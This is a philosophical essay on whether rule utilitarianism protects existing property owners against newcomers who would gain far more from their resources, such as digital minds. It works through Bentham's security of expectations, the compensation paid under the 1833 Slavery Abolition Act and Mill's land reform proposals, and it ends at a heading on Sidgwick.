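# Harsanyi's Rule Utilitarianism, Secure Expectations and the Protection of Existing Property

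## The question and the ideas it rests on

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge conduct, laws and institutions by what they do for the well-being of everyone affected. Rule utilitarianism applies this test to general rules and asks individuals to follow the rules that pass. The economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000), one of its chief defenders, argued that a society does better under stable moral rules than under case-by-case calculation, largely because people who know the rules can foresee how others will treat them and plan accordingly. Property owners depend on this foresight more than most people, since they build, save, lend and make wills because they expect to keep what they have. It is fairly clear how Harsanyi's argument applies to them when everyone concerned is roughly alike, but much less clear once someone arrives who would gain far more from the same resources.

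Shulman and Bostrom (2020) illustrate the difficulty in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Suppose that humans own nearly all the land, energy and machinery in the world, which they acquired without wrongdoing under rules that they all accept. Digital minds, meaning software with experiences, desires and interests that count morally, then come into existence through no fault of their own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. A utilitarian has to say who should get the energy.

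Whether anyone should create such beings is a separate question, and it involves a long dispute about what we owe to those who do not yet exist. Once the digital minds exist, that dispute no longer applies, and the remaining question is how to share with them.

### The terms

Utility is a measure of how well things go for someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that some utilitarians count only pleasure and pain, some count the satisfaction of preferences, and others use a longer list of goods such as health and knowledge. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) chose preferences, but only those a person would have after getting the facts right and thinking carefully. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as malice and envy. An owner's resentment of a thriving newcomer therefore doesn't count, but much of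 the argument is about how much weight to give an owner who loses a home after planning a life around it.

Harsanyi defines social utility as the average of the utilities of all members of society, while many utilitarians use the sum. The two rank options the same way when the number of members is fixed. It is fixed here because the newcomers have already arrived, so the arithmetic below can use the sum.

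The definitions of act and rule utilitarianism come from Harsanyi's *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985). For an act utilitarian, the right act is the one with the highest expected social utility in the situation at hand, where "expected" means that each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For a rule utilitarian, the right act is the one required by the correct moral rule, which is the rule that would yield the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations. Strictly, a rule utilitarian compares whole moral codes. A moral code is a complete set of such rules, including their exceptions, and Harsanyi assumes that everyone knows what it contains.

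A holding is a resource that someone now owns or controls under accepted rules. The word is familiar from the philosopher Robert Nozick, but using it here does not assume his theory. In Nozick (1974), *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a holding is just if its owner got it through just acquisition or just transfer, or through the correction of an earlier injustice, so whether it is just depends on its history. A utilitarian gives history no weight of its own. The way somebody came to own a farm can affect who should have it tomorrow only through its effects on people now and later, including what it has led the farmer to expect.

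Existing owners are the people whose holdings are in question. Newcomers are beings who come into existence after the holdings were established, or who already existed but gained recognised moral standing only afterwards. A newcomer may also be what Shulman and Bostrom call a super-beneficiary, a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They distinguish this from the more contested idea of a being whose interests matter more because its moral status is higher. A super-beneficiary need not have a higher moral status than a human.

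Nozick gave a well-known earlier version of this idea. He imagined "utility monsters", who get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to be sacrificed to the monster.

### Dividing one unit with no rules in play

If an owner and a newcomer had to share a resource to which neither had a prior claim, they would face what Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls the pure distribution problem. Sen describes it as dividing a cake of fixed size. Each person's utility depends only on their own slice, and each further crumb adds a little less utility than the one before. Economists call this added utility marginal utility. Total utility is greatest when marginal utility is the same for everyone, because otherwise moving a crumb from someone with lower marginal utility to someone with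 higher marginal utility would raise the total.

If everyone has the same utility function, the utilitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. Sen regards this equality as an accident. In his example, a "pleasure-wizard" gets twice as much utility as a disabled person from any given income. A utilitarian would give the wizard more income, so the disabled person would have fewer pounds as well as getting less utility from each one.

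A super-beneficiary is a pleasure-wizard on a larger scale. Let the owner's share of one unit be x, which leaves 1 − x for the newcomer. Let the owner's utility be the natural logarithm of the owner's share, and let the newcomer's be k times the logarithm of its own share, so that doubling its share does k times as much for the newcomer as doubling the owner's share does for the owner. The logarithm is a customary choice. The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2023), in *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, traces it to Daniel Bernoulli and explains what it amounts to: a one per cent rise in income is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The sum to maximise is

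ln x + k ln(1 − x).

Shifting a sliver of the resource to the owner adds utility at the rate 1/x and costs the newcomer utility at the rate k/(1 − x). The sum peaks where these are equal. That gives 1 − x = kx, and so

x = 1/(1 + k).

The owner's share is half when k is 1, a third when k is 2 (Sen's two-to-one ratio), and 0.01 per cent when k is 9,999.

Many ordinary newcomers can have the same effect as one utility monster. If 9,999 arrive, each with exactly the owner's utility function, the best division is an equal one among all ten thousand, and the owner again keeps 0.01 per cent. So the problem remains even if no single being could be thousands of times better at benefiting from things. A share of 0.01 per cent need not mean poverty, since the calculation settles how to divide a fixed total but not how large that total is. Shulman and Bostrom consider the same split as a compromise,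 and suggest that humans might find it nearly as good as owning everything if digital minds made the world rich enough.

The 0.01 per cent is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the choice of logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as a share shrinks towards zero, so taking the owner's last crumb is never justified, however large k is. If both utilities are linear instead, x for the owner and k(1 − x) for the newcomer, every transfer to the newcomer produces a net gain whenever k is above 1, so the owner gets nothing. Hooker, in *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, works out the cases in between, where utility is proportional to some power of the share, and finds that divisions become less lopsided as that power falls from one towards zero. The logarithmic result is the limit as the power approaches zero. Utility functions that curve more sharply than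 the logarithm leave the owner a larger share, as the last row below shows.

| Utility from a share s (the newcomer's is k times this) | Owner's best share, for k above 1 | With k = 9 | With k = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √s | 1/(1 + k²) | 1.2% | 0.000001% |
| ln s | 1/(1 + k) | 10% | 0.01% |
| −1/s | 1/(1 + √k) | 25% | 1% |

So the choice of curve matters a great deal to the owner, but someone who began with everything keeps less than half of it under any of these curves.

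For the problem to arise, k has to be a fact about how much the newcomer gains. Sen points out that one can always scale utilities to reflect moral importance, but the utilitarian answer is then right by construction and so uninformative. The value of k also has to hold at the relevant point. A human near starvation may get more from the next loaf than a digital mind would, whatever is true of the thousandth loaf. Multiplying a being's utility function by 9,999 changes none of its choices, so nobody could learn k just by watching what the newcomer prefers. Harsanyi thought that we compare utilities by imagining ourselves in another person's place, on the assumption that people's basic psychological reactions are much alike once we allow for differences of taste and upbringing. That assumption is much less secure for a new kind of mind.

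Some utilitarians would dismiss the problem. Quiggin, for example, calls talk of utility monsters nonsense. He treats utility as a device for comparing ways of distributing resources among people who are similar enough to count equally. If most non-monsters in a world with monsters would reject utilitarianism, he thinks that only shows the limits of the theory's scope. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants a guide to taxing billionaires, but it is harder for Harsanyi to adopt, because he held that his theory covers, in principle, all the interpersonal parts of morality. He could perhaps deny that the newcomers belong to the moral community, but if they do belong, their gains count towards the average like everyone else's.

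### The thought to be tested

So far the cake example has assumed that nobody already owns the cake and that its size is fixed. With existing property, someone has held the cake for years, and its size depends partly on what people expect to happen to it. Sen notes that when the division affects the total, a utilitarian has to count that effect and stop transfers at the point where the gains no longer exceed the losses.

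Harsanyi claims that rule utilitarians can count this effect properly and act utilitarians cannot. In his example, an act utilitarian would break a promise whenever breaking it did slightly more good than keeping it. Act utilitarians consider only what this one act causes, and one broken promise does so little damage to trust that the damage is easily outweighed. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if everybody knew in advance that promises lapse under such conditions. People would feel insecure about the future. This is an expectation effect, the harm a known rule does by making people less sure of what is coming. They would also be less willing to do useful work now for a reward later. This is an incentive effect, the harm a known rule does by changing what people are prepared to do. Harsanyi concluded that society is better off with stable rights that nobody may override for the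 sake of immediate social utility, except perhaps in some very rare and special cases.

The argument about promises might also apply to a house or a pension. The baseline division would leave the owner 0.01 per cent and take the rest. Considered on its own, this would raise social utility, but it would also break expectations whose security is itself valuable. The idea to be tested is that the best moral code might therefore forbid it.

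With logarithmic utilities and k = 9,999, letting the owner keep half the resource instead of a ten-thousandth makes the owner better off by about 8.5 units of utility and the newcomer worse off by about 6,930. For the half share to produce more total utility, security would have to be worth about 800 times what the owner personally stands to lose. One owner's distress is hardly likely to be worth that much, though the rule's effects on many other people's conduct might be. With k = 9, the required multiple is only a little over two, and preventing a modest loss of saving and investment could be worth that much. The strength of the case for existing owners therefore depends on how much more the super-beneficiary gains from the resource than the owner does, which is awkward for an argument for secure rights.

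A rule utilitarian could reach any of three verdicts about existing holdings. Under permanent protection, owners keep what they have and may pass it on, however much newcomers would gain from redistribution. Under temporary protection, owners keep their holdings until some foreseeable point, such as their own death or the end of a long notice period, after which the holdings may be redistributed. Under no protection, the baseline division applies as soon as the newcomers arrive.

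If the harm lies in upsetting plans that living people have already made, protection can end once those people have died or have had time to make new plans. Permanent protection requires the stronger premise that a code does more harm than good if it ever makes holdings available to newcomers, even with generations of warning. Existing owners get no protection if the newcomers' gains are large enough to outweigh both the broken plans and the damage to incentives, or if the arrival of super-beneficiaries is one of the very rare and special cases that Harsanyi allowed for.

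## Bentham on the security of property, 1780s to 1832

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English legal theorist who gave utilitarianism its classic form, argued for secure expectations long before Harsanyi and applied the argument directly to property. His main statement of it is in *Principles of the Civil Code*, which goes back to manuscripts of the 1780s. Bentham left others to publish much of his work. According to Kaswan's *An Equality of Security*, he gave papers to Étienne Dumont, a pastor from Geneva, who published a French version in 1802. The English edition of 1843 combines Dumont's version with the original manuscripts, so some of the phrasing is probably Dumont's.

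### Property as an expectation

Bentham starts from the fact that people look ahead. They feel pleasure and pain in advance, and can plan their lives only if they can count on something. He calls this expectation, and describes it as a chain that links a person's present to their future and extends to the generations after them. Without law, expectation is weak. In chapter 8 he imagines a hunter who has hidden a deer in a cave, and who can hope to keep it only while he stays awake and no stronger rival finds it. For Bentham, property begins when the law makes such a hope secure enough to plan on.

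For Bentham, to own a field is to have a settled expectation of benefiting from it. Someone who loses the field loses its crops and also suffers a separate harm, which Bentham calls the "pain of disappointed expectation". He does not think owners have a natural right to their property, since the law that created it could have created a different arrangement. He defends their holdings, often fiercely, but only because of the consequences of taking them away.

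David Hume had given part of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought possessions cause quarrels because they are scarce and easy to carry off, and because people are generous mainly to family and friends. Everyone gains if each person leaves the others' things alone on condition that they do the same. This convention develops gradually, much as two rowers fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Its first rule is that people keep what they already have, partly because we become attached to things we have long used and can easily do without things we have never had. Hume admitted that a single act of justice, such as returning a fortune to a miser, may do harm, but he thought the whole scheme worth keeping.

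Hume and Bentham both used an old story about the boy Cyrus, later king of Persia. A big boy with a small coat had forced a small boy with a large coat to swap. Cyrus, acting as judge, let the swap stand because each coat now fitted its wearer, and his teacher told him he should have asked whose coat it was. A super-beneficiary is in the big boy's position. But Hume's convention rests on mutual advantage, so it gives newcomers a reason to respect existing holdings only if they gain from it too. Bentham counts everyone's happiness, whether or not they can help or hurt anyone, so he must show that the small boy's security is worth more than the better fit.

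### Why security outranks equality

Bentham did not think existing holdings were well distributed. He held that each extra portion of wealth adds less happiness than the one before. In chapter 6 he compares a thousand labourers, who have enough to live on and a little to spare, with a prince as rich as all of them together. The prince may be five or even ten times as happy as the average labourer, but not a thousand times. Bentham's late notes, *Pannomial Fragments*, lower the limit further, to at most about twice the happiness of a person on £10 a year. Taking £1 a year from someone with £100,000 and giving it to someone with £10 therefore increases total happiness. If these immediate effects were all that mattered, he wrote, a legislator should keep transferring wealth until fortunes were equal or nearly so.

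Like Sen's cake example, this argument gives everyone the same utility function. Bentham was open about that assumption. He set aside differences in people's sensitivity because nobody can measure them, and because he thought no general rule was possible otherwise. A super-beneficiary differs from other people in exactly this way, so Bentham's argument for equal shares does not apply to one. He did raise a related problem in an appendix to the *Civil Code*, where he wrote that a sick man who needs medicine and sea-bathing would not be as happy as a robust neighbour with the same wealth.

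Against the benefits of a transfer, Bentham set four evils that follow from attacks on property:

- Non-possession is simply being without the thing. Bentham calls it a negative evil.
- The pain of loss is what owners feel when they lose something on which they had built their plans. It is worse for a house that has been in the family for generations, or a farm that the owner improved by hand.
- The fear of loss affects other owners, who hide or guard what they have and enjoy it less.
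- The destruction of industry follows when people stop working for a future in which somebody may take the product.

The evils of non-possession and the pain of loss affect only the victim, but fear and idleness can spread through a whole society. Harsanyi's expectation and incentive effects correspond closely to fear and idleness.

Bentham guessed that losing a quarter of a fortune takes away more happiness than doubling it would add. With logarithmic utility, doubling a fortune adds about 2.4 times as much as losing a quarter of it subtracts, so his guess holds only if the pain of losing wealth is at least 1.4 times as bad as being without it. A multiple of 1.4 could come close to protecting an owner's half share from a newcomer who benefits nine times as much, where the required multiple is a little over two. It is far below the 800 or so required when the newcomer benefits 9,999 times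 as much, and in that case nearly all of the case for the owner has to come from fear and lost industry among everyone else.

Bentham thought these wider effects were enormous. In *Pannomial Fragments* he says that a thorough levelling would destroy first happiness and then existence, since nobody would work without hope of keeping the product. He therefore ranked subsistence and security above abundance and equality among the four things he wanted the law to promote, and allowed measures for equality only where they left established expectations alone. In chapter 11 he concludes that the legislator should maintain whatever distribution exists. Those who worked the land owned it in America, rented it in England, were tied to it in Hungary and were slaves in Russia. He would have preserved all four arrangements, though he admitted that they did not produce the same amount of happiness.

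Bentham argues in part that no redistribution for the sake of equality could be the last. People save and spend at different rates, so fortunes would diverge again the next day, and the legislator would have the same reason to intervene as before. A revolution or a conquest also wrecks property, but people recover from it because they expect it to end. In the appendix he adds that every birth would call for a fresh division. The same reasoning applies to newcomers who are super-beneficiaries. If the arrival of one group is enough to justify taking other people's holdings, the arrival of a second group justifies taking from the first, and anyone who expects more arrivals has little reason to build anything.

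That is a good argument against keeping everyone's holdings equal at all times, but a weaker one against a utilitarian, who wants happiness and can stop redistributing once the harm from fear and idleness exceeds the gains. Bentham told the advocates of moderate levelling that their principle gave them no place to stop, which is true of equality but not of utility. He also thought people's willingness to work was fairly hard to destroy. In his view, a single act of violence causes some apprehension, but it takes a lasting cause, such as a tyrannical government, to make people give up. A transfer that everyone believed to be the last might therefore do limited damage, but it would be hard to convince people that it was the last.

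Bentham's evidence for the larger claim is mostly a contrast between the decay of Asia Minor, Greece and Egypt under Ottoman rule and the prosperity of the North American colonies. Much besides property law differed between those places. The American example is also awkward for defenders of existing owners, because the colonists were newcomers who got more out of the land than its inhabitants did. Bentham praised William Penn's settlers for being peaceful and just, and described the earlier inhabitants as hordes without fixed homes. If firm expectations exist only under settled law, people who live outside such law have very little that his principle would protect.

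### Death and advance notice

In chapter 12, Bentham explains why this protection need not be permanent. He calls time "the only mediator" between the conflicting aims of security and equality. An owner's hopes and fears end at death, so the law can then promote equality without disappointing anybody, provided it acts before anyone else has come to count on the estate. He suggests that the law might limit what people can leave by will, to prevent very large accumulations, and might redirect estates when the owner leaves neither a will nor close family.

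Under the rules in Bentham's chapter on succession, a widow keeps half of the couple's common property and the children share the rest equally, daughters included. If there are no children, the parents inherit, and after them the brothers and sisters and their descendants. If none of these relatives survive, the estate goes to the public revenue, though surviving grandparents and other relations in the ascending line receive the interest as an annuity. Bentham argues that an uncle's hope of inheriting is feeble, and that a clear law would either prevent it from forming or extinguish it "without violence".

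In 1795 he turned this into a plan for funding the British state, *Supply without burthen; or escheat vice taxation*. Escheat is the old rule that property without an heir passes to the Crown. Bentham wanted to extend it to all estates without near relations, by which he meant roughly those too closely related to marry, and to let the owners of such estates bequeath only half their property. The government was then planning to tax inheritances that went to collateral relatives, and he thought his scheme far gentler. An heir who has to pay a tax first thinks of the whole estate as his and then has to give up part of it, while a distant cousin who has always known that the law gives him nothing feels no loss. The state could therefore take much more from the cousin while causing less pain.

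Bentham held that expectation extends to later generations, so death is not quite as clean a break as this suggests. He counted the future benefit of heirs among the things that make a loss hurt. A man who has worked all his life to leave his daughter a house suffers while he is still alive if he learns that she won't get it. Bentham accepted this for close family, and in chapter 17 he condemns the Ottoman practice by which the Sultan took a dead official's fortune and left the children destitute. So property can be redistributed mainly when people die without close relatives. A family that produced a child in every generation could keep much of its fortune indefinitely, and newcomers might wait centuries for such families to die out.

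If a law has to go against what people expect, Bentham advises that it should "begin to have effect at a distant period". The present generation will notice no change, and the young will grow up prepared for the new arrangement. A law delayed in this way can apply to any property, not only to childless estates, because even an owner's descendants will never come to expect to keep the property.

A transfer announced long in advance would still cost living owners something. Suppose a government announces that all land will pass to newcomers in fifty years. The price of land reflects all the rent that buyers expect from it, with later rent counting for less. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, rent from beyond the fiftieth year makes up about 23 per cent of the price, so an owner who was about to sell loses that share of the land's value on the day of the announcement. With a hundred years' notice,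 the loss is about 5 per cent. However long the notice, owners will also stop draining fields and planting trees as the date approaches.

Under Bentham's reasoning, newcomers can most easily claim things that nobody holds yet. Someone who digs up a diamond can hide it, so he will expect to keep it whatever the law is, and taking it from him will hurt him. Nobody can hide a mine, a shipwreck or an island, so a law made beforehand can assign these to someone other than the finder without disappointing anyone. Bentham would still reward finders to encourage discovery.

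Bentham's instruction to maintain the existing distribution of property was a rule for serving living people's expectations, and it did not apply where they had none. His treatment of monasteries, which could outlast all their current members, shows this. He agreed with the governments that dissolved monasteries, but he objected to the way they threw out the monks. He would only have forbidden the monasteries to take new members, so that the monks could live out their lives as they had planned and the property would become free for other uses as their number fell. Likewise, he wanted to abolish useless public offices while fully compensating the people who held them.

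P. J. Kelly, in *Utilitarianism and Distributive Justice* (1990), reads Bentham's disappointment-preventing principle as a guide to reform that moves towards a more equal distribution while honouring the expectations people formed under the old one. Kaswan, who draws on Kelly, lists three direct ways to reduce inequality that Bentham allowed: moderate taxes with due notice, limited redistribution to prevent unrest, and changes to inheritance law, which Bentham preferred.

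*Direct and indirect utilitarianism in Bentham's theory of adjudication* (Ferraro, 2010) sets out a dispute about who may apply the principle. Gerald Postema holds that Bentham's judges should weigh the expectations at stake in each case against the other consequences, and may depart from the written law. John Dinwiddy replied that they must apply the law as it stands. A judge who foresees a bad result can suspend the decision and propose an amendment, but the legislature then decides. Ferraro finds that Dinwiddy's reading fits the texts better. It also protects owners better. On Postema's reading, a court could give a farm to a newcomer whenever the newcomer's gain outweighed the harm to security, which is close to the case-by-case reasoning that Harsanyi rejected. On Dinwiddy's reading, the farmer keeps the farm until the legislature changes a general rule, and the legislature can give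 notice of the change.

### Slavery and the cost of waiting

All these methods make somebody wait. Slavery, to which Bentham devotes a chapter, is their hardest test because the people who must wait are themselves property.

Bentham had no doubt that abolishing slavery would increase happiness. He argued that nobody chooses to be a slave, that one master may own thousands, and that free workers produce so much more that former slaves would create more wealth than their masters lost. But he wanted emancipation to be gradual so that it would not ruin the owners. Slaves could buy their freedom at a price agreed with their masters. He rejected a price fixed by law, since a master who disliked it would keep his slaves too poor and ignorant ever to pay. When an owner died without direct heirs, the slaves would go free. At every other inheritance, the law might free a tenth of them by lot, a loss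 the heir would hardly feel because he had not yet formed a definite idea of what the estate was worth.

Freeing a tenth of an estate's slaves at each inheritance would be very slow. If the lottery were the only measure, 53 per cent would still be enslaved after six inheritances, or 180 years if inheritances came thirty years apart. Bentham meant the lottery to work alongside other measures, but he set no date by which slavery had to end.

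Bentham thought that slaves still waiting to be freed would feel the lack of freedom less if they had never known it, and that the lottery would give hope even to those it passed over. But he did not count the harm of the years of forced labour themselves. The same imbalance runs through his whole theory, in which an owner who loses something suffers a positive pain and a person who never had it suffers only a negative evil. He was right that disappointment is an additional harm, but happiness that someone misses should count as much as happiness that someone loses. In any case, a slave's suffering is a positive pain.

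A little arithmetic shows how much this omission matters. Suppose that moving a holding costs its owner one unit of happiness a year and gives the other side r units a year. Moving it at once also does a one-off harm H, made up of disappointment, fear and lost industry. If waiting T years would avoid H entirely, the wait is worthwhile only when

T < H/(r − 1).

Let H be 10, so the shock is as bad as ten years without the holding. If r is 1.2, it is worth waiting up to fifty years. The limit falls to fifteen months if r is 9, and to about nine hours if r is 9,999. Bentham's delays depend on how long owners and their families survive, regardless of how much the other side stands to gain.

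Waiting a lifetime for the sake of owners therefore makes sense only if H is very large or r is close to 1. Bentham thought H was large, warning that a sudden and violent emancipation might do a thousand times more harm than good. But he also reported that some Polish landowners had freed all their serfs at once, and that their farmers then paid them more and their land rose in value. Those landowners acted voluntarily, so their example can't show how others would have reacted to compulsion, but it suggests that immediate freedom need not ruin anyone. And if free labour produces more than the masters lose, a state could free everyone immediately and compensate the owners, as Parliament did to some extent in 1833.

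Bentham was less considerate towards slave traders. In a letter of 1789, he supported the prime minister, William Pitt, in refusing to compensate them, according to an article excerpted by the blog Butterflies and Wheels. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Bentham wanted every reform to fully compensate the people it hurts. The historian Fred Rosen has defended Bentham's position on slavery as more sophisticated than critics allow, according to a review quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Did he though?*.

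Bentham might have refused to add up gains and losses in this way. *Principles of the Civil Code* argues that if it is right to ruin one person to enrich others, there is no limit to how many one may ruin. *Bentham's Equality-Sensitive Utilitarianism* (2009) builds on Rosen's claim that Bentham would not sacrifice anyone's fundamental interests for a larger total. That reading would protect an owner from a utility monster, but it would not support a slaveholder's claim, because the slave's freedom is at least as fundamental an interest as the slaveholder's estate.

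People without property need security too. Bentham describes slaves as people with no tomorrow, who squander or hide what they earn because a master can take it. His friend William Thompson (1775–1833), an Irish political economist, extended the point to wage labourers. Kaswan explains that Thompson thought people who must accept oppressive work or starve also have no real security, and that the law should secure to workers everything they produce. On this view, leaving existing holdings in place can protect one group's expectations by preventing another group from forming any.

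Bentham partly accepted this. In chapter 14 he ranks the claim of the destitute above an owner's claim to superfluous wealth, because he thinks death is a worse evil than the disappointment of losing a limited part of a surplus. Quinn (1994), in *Jeremy Bentham on the Relief of Indigence*, finds that Bentham likewise concluded in his poor law manuscripts that relief should be a public responsibility. Newcomers who would otherwise perish could therefore claim support without waiting for any owner to die, but those who already had enough to live on would have to wait, even if they could make far better use of the property.

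## Slave owners, landlords and the worth of an expectation, 1833 to 1907

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, the year after Bentham's death. The roughly 800,000 enslaved people already living in the colonies concerned only then gained the legal standing of persons. Their claims were to their own bodies and labour, which others held as property. Parliament had to decide what it owed the slave owners.

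### The terms of abolition

In the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament declared it just to free the slaves and to pay "reasonable Compensation" to those who would lose their services. Slavery ended in law on 1 August 1834, and children under six went free at once. Everyone older became an "apprenticed labourer" and had to keep working for the same person, until August 1840 in the fields and until August 1838 in other jobs. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week. According to King's Collections, apprentices worked three quarters of the week without pay and earned wages for the rest.

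Apprenticeship preserved much of the old property. An employer could sell the right to an apprentice's labour or leave it in a will, provided this did not split up a family. In return, the employer had to supply food, clothing, lodging and medical care at the level colonial law already required for slaves. Apprentices could buy an early discharge, even against the employer's wishes, by paying the appraised value of the work they still owed.

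The owners received £20 million, about 40 per cent of annual government spending. Section 24 of the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) empowered the Treasury to borrow the money. The colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, had first proposed a £15 million loan. The Spectator remarked on 1 June 1833 that nobody in England expected the planters to repay a shilling of it, and reported a fortnight later that Stanley had replaced the loan with the larger grant. Historians at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The average award was therefore around £430.

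The freed people received no money or land. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* notes that their apprenticeship ended in 1838. This was two years early for the field workers, but the owners kept their £20 million.

### Whether a slave owner had a claim

The House of Lords debated compensation on 4 June 1833, according to Hansard, the official parliamentary record. Lord St Vincent, presenting a petition from planters and merchants, pointed out that Parliament had itself created this kind of property. In the 1770s it had invited foreigners to lend money on the security of colonial "lands and slaves", and as late as 1818 it had laid down how to draw up such mortgages. If Parliament now set the law aside in the name of "abstract right", he saw no point at which it could stop, and he thought the whole fabric of society would split. Bentham made the same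 argument, that ruining one owner alarms all the others.

The Earl of Ripon, speaking for the government, found property in human beings repugnant, but since the law had created it, he thought the nation shared the guilt and should share the cost of putting things right. Lord Suffield agreed that those who had tolerated slavery should pay something, but he denied that slaves had ever been property. He held that they were stolen goods, and that it didn't matter who had stolen them. If someone wrongly locked a man in a madhouse, Suffield said, the years he had spent there would not make him a lunatic. The slave was "a plundered man" and was owed restitution. Once he had it, the owners and the taxpayers could settle the bill between themselves however they liked. Ripon's argument gives the nation a reason to pay, but it does not show that the owners should receive the money.

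A utilitarian can't dismiss the owners as quickly as Suffield did. A widow who lost the interest from a plantation mortgage would be just as frightened and poor whether or not that income came from a crime. The wider alarm depends on whether other owners think their own property is of the same sort. St Vincent himself admitted that the country was united on abolition, so a man who owned a house in Leeds had little reason to fear for it. Lenders had more reason to worry because they had advanced money on the word of Parliament, and the Duke of Wellington presented a petition signed by some of the leading bankers of the City of London. The argument from security was therefore stronger for the mortgage holders than for the planters.

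The owners had also had some warning. According to Hansard, Stanley told the Commons in May 1833 that the men who abolished the slave trade in 1807 had already looked forward to emancipation. On this view, anyone who bought a slave in the 1820s took a known risk. But St Vincent's law on mortgages dates from after 1807. Parliament had been warning owners of abolition while assuring them that their property was secure, and it is hard to say what they ought to have concluded.

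Several critics accepted compensation but objected to paying it twice. The Monthly Repository, a Unitarian journal, argued in July 1833 that if the nation paid for the slaves, there was no excuse for extracting the price again from their labour. That month, according to Hansard, one member told the Commons that he would gladly give £20 million for complete emancipation, but that adding apprenticeship would give the planters far more than justice allowed. At 5 per cent interest, six years of an income are worth about a quarter of the same income for ever, so six years of apprenticeship, at three quarters of a person's labour, were worth at most 19 per cent of the value of owning all of that labour permanently.

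Delay and payment both soften the same disappointment, so a government that has paid has much less reason to wait. Ministers also wanted delay to give the colonies time to adapt their laws and to keep the sugar estates working. Wellington doubted that freed people would work for wages at all, but this worry about output does not show that an owner's expectations deserved both kinds of protection.

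Perhaps the best case for the £20 million was that it bought the planters' cooperation. Wellington said that Parliament could not carry out abolition without the colonial legislatures, which the planters controlled. The payment may have been worth making even if the nation owed the owners nothing, just as it can be right to pay a ransom to a kidnapper.

### Mill on landlords

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the leading utilitarian of the next generation, thought justice required the payment. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1848), he wrote that slavery could have no place in a just society. But he held that where the state had legalised it for generations, abolishing it without full compensation would be "another wrong". He praised the Act of 1833 as one of the most virtuous things a nation had ever done.

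Mill held that possession should become a complete title if nobody challenges it in court for a moderate number of years, even if the property was first taken by force. Witnesses die, innocent people build on what they have, and after a generation undoing the wrong usually does more harm than leaving it. He denied that this reasoning could save a bad institution, because a bad law repeats its wrong for as long as it lasts. He therefore thought that the age of slavery was no reason to keep it, though it was a reason to pay the slaveholder. These views are consistent only because he separated a claim to the thing from a claim to its money value.

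Mill applied the same separation to land. He thought property rests on the right of producers to what they have made or saved, and nobody made the land. Others lose nothing when producers keep what they have made, since it would not otherwise exist. But it is some hardship, he wrote, to be born and find all of nature already taken, with "no place left for the new-comer". He held that private ownership of land is unjust unless it is good for everyone, newcomers included. Its main defence is that nobody will drain a bog without long and secure possession afterwards. Mill thought this defence held only where landowners improved their land, which in Ireland they mostly did not. According to a guide to his thought by Essential Scholars (2023), he believed that landed property in Britain had grown up as a way of limiting violence over ownership and had no utilitarian justification to begin with.

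On Mill's view, landowners therefore have a right against the state to compensation, but not to the land itself. The state owes them the land's market value or a yearly income equal to what the land brought in, plus something extra if they are specially attached to the place. Mill called this claim "indefeasible", meaning that nothing can cancel it. If the state compensated the owners, it could take all the land in the country, just as it takes a strip of land to build a railway.

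For Mill, an owner's claim to compensation depended on whether the state had given good reason to rely on the arrangement. He thought it absurd to compensate anyone for a change in tariffs, which everybody knows may vary from year to year, or for the loss of a Tudor monopoly that the Crown could always revoke. He also wanted to cap what any one person could inherit. When someone died without a will, he wanted the state to take what was left of the estate once the children had enough to start them in life.

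In 1870 Mill helped to draft a programme for the Land Tenure Reform Association, a campaigning body that he chaired. In *Programme of the Land Tenure Reform Association, with an Explanatory Statement* (1871), he explained its best-known proposal. The state would value all the land in the country and leave past gains alone. From then on it would tax increases in rent that came from the growth of population and wealth rather than from anything the owner had done. Owners who objected could sell to the state, then or at any later time, at the original valuation plus the worth of any improvements they had since made.

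Suppose a field brings in £40 a year. Buyers expect the rent to grow by 1 per cent a year, and they want a return of 5 per cent. They will pay

40/(0.05 − 0.01) = £1,000.

If they expected no growth, they would pay 40/0.05, or £800. So £200 of today's price pays for increases that have not happened yet, and a tax on all future increases would destroy that £200. The option to sell matters because an owner who can always sell the field for £1,000 loses none of its present value, however heavy the tax.

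Suppose that a town grows up nearby and the rent rises to £100. Without the tax, and with the same growth still expected, the field would be worth £2,500, and the owner would have gained £1,500 for doing nothing. Under Mill's plan the state could take up to £60 of the rent each year. If it took the whole £60, the owner would do better to sell for £1,000, and the gain of £1,500 would go to the public.

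The state could afford to buy even without the town. If it borrowed £1,000 at 3 per cent, it would pay £30 a year in interest and collect £40 in rent, which would keep rising. As Mill put it, private buyers never pay as much for a distant profit as it is worth to a state, which does not die.

Mill's plan permanently protects the present value of an owner's land, but not any later increase that comes from other people's efforts. If newcomers with money bid up the price of land, as a growing town does, the tax would collect most of the increase. A newcomer who could gain enormously from the land but has no money to bid does not raise its price at all. Market value depends on what people can pay, which may be a very poor guide to how much well-being they would get from the land.

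The American reformer Henry George thought that Mill had conceded far too much. In "Claim of Land Owners to Compensation", a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he called private property in land a wrong like chattel slavery. He granted in *Land and People* that some owners had paid for their land, but argued that sellers could pass on only the title they had, and that those titles went back to murder and robbery. Suffield had made the same argument about the horse, and it has the same weakness for a utilitarian. Refusing compensation would ruin a shopkeeper who put his savings into a small plot last year, even if the land was stolen in the Middle Ages.

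### Sidgwick's two kinds of justice

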